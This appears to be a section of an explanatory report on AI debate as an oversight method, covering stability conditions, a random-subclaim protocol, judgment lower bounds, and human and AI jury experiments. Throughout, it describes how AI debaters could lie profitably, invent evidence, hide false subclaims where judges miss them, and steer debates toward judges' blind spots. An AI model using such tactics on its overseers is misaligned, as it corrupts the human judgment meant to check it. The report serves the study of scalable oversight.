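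Suppose that all ten subclaims are true. The critic can still say that the claim is false and that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. If the chosen subclaim also breaks into ten, the critic can give each part 99 percent, which is consistent with its earlier answer. After three rounds, its estimate is off by only 0.001 when the judge checks it. With ρ set to 4, the critic would have lost 1/256, or about 0.004, by telling the truth from the start, so it does better by lying.

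Setting ρ to 10 would remove this incentive, but an honest proposer facing an honest critic would then earn only 1/10,000. The developer has to choose between accepting more delicate arguments and keeping the reward large enough to learn from.

The original theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision of the paper contains the corrected proof.

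### What the theorem promises each player

In a debate with d rounds, an honest proposer that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any critic, even one with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee for the critic is weaker. For any proposer strategy, some critic with comparable computing power can limit the proposer's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This limit holds whether or not the argument is stable. If no stable argument exists, debate may reject a true claim, but the proposer still cannot gain by answering many questions wrongly.

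The qualification "many questions" is necessary because the result concerns an average, so a proposer could still get away with wrong answers to a few rare questions. The best critic depends on the proposer's strategy, so the theory describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response.

### Checking a random subclaim

In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on how subclaims combine into a conclusion, for example by majority vote. Each round then runs as follows:

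1. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must add up to the conclusion it is defending.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, the proposer loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

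After the last round, the judge checks the remaining statement, and the proposer wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even without information about which papers were misreported, a critic that checks one of the 66 at random will find a misreported one at least a quarter of the time.

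A paper may itself be too complicated for the judge to assess, so the debate may have to go deeper. With three such levels, the critic has about a one in four chance of staying on a false statement at each level, and so about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching one the judge can reject. About 190 debates then give a 95 percent chance of catching the lie. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, statements at the bottom.

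If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, it loses immediately, because a single misreport could change the outcome. The table shows how the work grows as the majority narrows. It uses exact fractions, which reduce the figure of 190 to 174.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest misreports if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a misreport | Debates needed for a 95% chance, three levels |
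|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 22 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | about 374,000 |

For other ways of combining subclaims, the critic gives each subclaim a weight. It makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Mathematicians call this smallest sum the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the errors overturn the conclusion, drawing a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight gives the critic at least a 1/ρ chance of finding one.

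These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to every question separately, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. An honest proposer with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a dishonest proposer, provided the judge is right.

### Why better rules cannot cut the work much further

Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol of this kind needs a minimum number of judgments. If every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − e, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgments. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5 percent error rate, the minimum is 58. The protocol's 190 debates are about three times that, and the number of debates grows with ρ and d in the same way as the minimum.

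The majority example shows why. A liar could misreport 17 of the 66 papers at random and hide each lie at the lower levels in the same way. Any single statement the checker asks about would then have roughly a 1 in 64 chance of being false. Until the checker reaches a false one, the dishonest argument looks exactly like an honest one. Seeing the entire argument in advance or choosing each check based on the earlier ones would not help.

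The limit assumes that the checker can learn about the statements only by asking for judgments. A critic that already knows the subject may identify the false one directly, as critics sometimes did in the mathematics experiments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use the critic's ability to beat the limit. A protocol might also use knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict. Comparable methods in complexity theory examine the inner workings of the procedure being checked, but Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgment, since it would be like reading the judge's source code.

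### True claims that only fragile arguments support

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but the proposer can't defend it by counting papers. A mathematical proof has the same problem, since one wrong step can make it invalid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Barnes had pointed out this difficulty.

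A proposer may be able to find an argument that holds even if some of its evidence is unreliable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a programmer whose code is under review does this by adding overlapping tests. For mathematics, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact claims. But some expert knowledge may fit neither approach. For instance, a researcher's sense of which experiment to run next may be sound even if it doesn't break down into independent pieces of evidence.

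Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments. Where a question has none, the rules may encourage exaggeration. Suppose the true count is 50 and the debate has only one level. A proposer that reports 50 is certain to lose. If it reports 66, it misreports 16 papers, but a single check will miss them 76 percent of the time. With three levels, it could win more than 98 percent of individual debates, and so learn to invent evidence even though its answer is correct.

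Repeating the debate many times would expose the exaggeration. But the honest proposer would still lose, so the reward would give it no reason to report the true count. A developer could partially reward the proposer for saying that it has no sufficiently stable argument, but the proposer might then say this to avoid difficult questions.

### Whether training would find the honest strategies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good critic exists, but their proof does not show that training will produce one. They construct the critic by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the proposer can tell them apart from the truth. They point out that nobody can run this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The critic in their proof must also represent every combination of true and false subclaims, so the bound on its size grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims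 in each breakdown. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

The equilibrium result also has strict conditions. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, it guarantees that the proposer is right on more than 95 percent of questions only if the required kind of argument exists for all but about 4 in 100,000 questions. Each player's payoff must also be within about 0.00004 of the best available, while the judge's final check can be worth up to 1. Ordinary noise in training could easily hide differences that small.

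Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each proposer update, so that the proposer always faces a strong response. The small models described in the previous section were trained under similar rewards and did not come close to playing this well, though larger models might do better.

Li and colleagues' protocol sets an easier training target because honest players don't need to predict their opponent. The critic's job is also mechanical. In simple cases such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could do the sampling, leaving no critic that could learn to bluff.

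However, a liar in the three-level example still wins 63 of every 64 debates. If each debate gives a separate reward, honesty raises the average reward only from 0.984 to 1. A developer could instead reward the proposer only for winning all 190 debates on a question, so the liar would have about a 5 percent chance of reward. This gives the proposer a much stronger incentive to be honest, but judging each answer would take 190 debates.

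Someone also has to confirm that the subclaims support the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily recognize a valid breakdown. If the judge accepts one that looks relevant but isn't, the conclusion can be false even when every subclaim is true, and randomly checking subclaims won't reveal the error. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge by default, and a misleading breakdown is an obvious way to do that under these rules.

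### When the final judgment is wrong

Both protocols reduce a large dispute to one small question, then treat the judge's answer as the truth. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true statements but always recognizes false ones. An honest proposer then has about a 15 percent chance of winning all 190 debates, while a dishonest one has less than a 1 percent chance. Training still favours honesty, although most correct answers receive no reward. The developer could allow a few losses, but would then need around 800 debates to reliably tell an honest proposer from a dishonest one.

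If the judge's errors follow a pattern, they can reward dishonesty over honesty. Suppose the honest explanation is technical, and the judge wrongly rejects 3 percent of its true statements. The dishonest explanation is simpler, and the judge rejects only 1 percent of its true statements. The honest proposer then loses 3 percent of its debates and the dishonest one only about 2.5 percent, even though the judge catches every false statement it sees.

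Stability offers some protection when the judge wrongly believes particular false statements. If the judge would accept 5 of the 17 misreported papers, random checks can still find the other 12. If the argument depends on one paper, a single mistaken belief is enough to hide the flaw. The proposer can weaken the protection from stability because it chooses how to word the subclaims, and can learn to put as many of its false statements as possible where the judge will miss them.

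Human judges make systematic errors. In the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used, readers identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Only about 30 percent could tell which side had used manipulative rhetoric. Those who could tell chose the manipulative side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others.

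These readers judged whole debates, so they might do much better on a single small statement. Those who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. This could mean that narrow factual questions help people judge well, or that better judges were more likely to look at the physical evidence.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

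One way to allow for patterned errors is to assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, without assuming which ones. Before the debate, the critic commits to a rule for which of the judge's possible answers it may rewrite, and the rule can cover only that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer wins only if its argument would survive errors in any set of answers that small.

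The critic's rule for rejecting judgments would be far too long to write down, but the debaters can question a saved copy of the critic instead. They ask the copy whether it would reject a particular judgment, then reset it before asking about the next one. Random test questions show whether it rejects too many. Cross-examination uses the same method, but here the purpose is to keep the critic consistent about which judgments it rejects.

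It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. A judge might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions people ordinarily ask, but if training teaches the debaters to end every debate on a question the judge gets wrong, it could be wrong every time. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters end on, but measuring the judge's errors on them requires reliable answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

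The critic may also have too much power. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bears on any one dispute, so a critic that chooses its rule after hearing the topic could defeat even a sound argument by overruling every judgment that matters. Developers could raise the critic's allowance until debate stops producing useful answers, then lower it slightly. That would show roughly how much protection is possible while debate remains useful, but not whether that much is enough.

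### Juries and shared blind spots

Debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, as Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). Another possible remedy is to replace the judge with a jury. Juries help when their members make fairly independent mistakes, but they can amplify an error the members share.

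If three jurors are each completely unreliable on a different topic, a debater could mislead any one of them by steering the debate to that juror's weak topic. The debater could never mislead two at once, so a majority vote would always be correct.

The table shows what happens when jurors vote independently and all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so that each has the same chance of being right on a given question.

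| Number of jurors | Majority is right when each juror has a 70% chance | Majority is right when each juror has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

A larger jury does better on ordinary questions and worse on questions that mislead most people. A test on ordinary questions would therefore make the larger jury look safer, but a trained debater would have good reason to look for questions that mislead it.

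Carro and colleagues found some evidence that juries of people judge debates more accurately than individuals. They reanalysed individual judgments they had already collected, and when they combined these by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When they gave confident jurors more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People judging alone reached 57.6 percent after a debate. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

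Juries of AI judges did less well. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to begin with true beliefs and others with false ones. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three judges discussed a case, a judge who was the only one to start with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who was the only one to start with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

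In seven-member panels that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, whereas panels of identical models showed a small decline that could be due to chance. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of varying personas.

The debaters in these experiments argued for statements the researchers assigned. They did not search for claims that most of the jury would misjudge, as training would reward them for doing.
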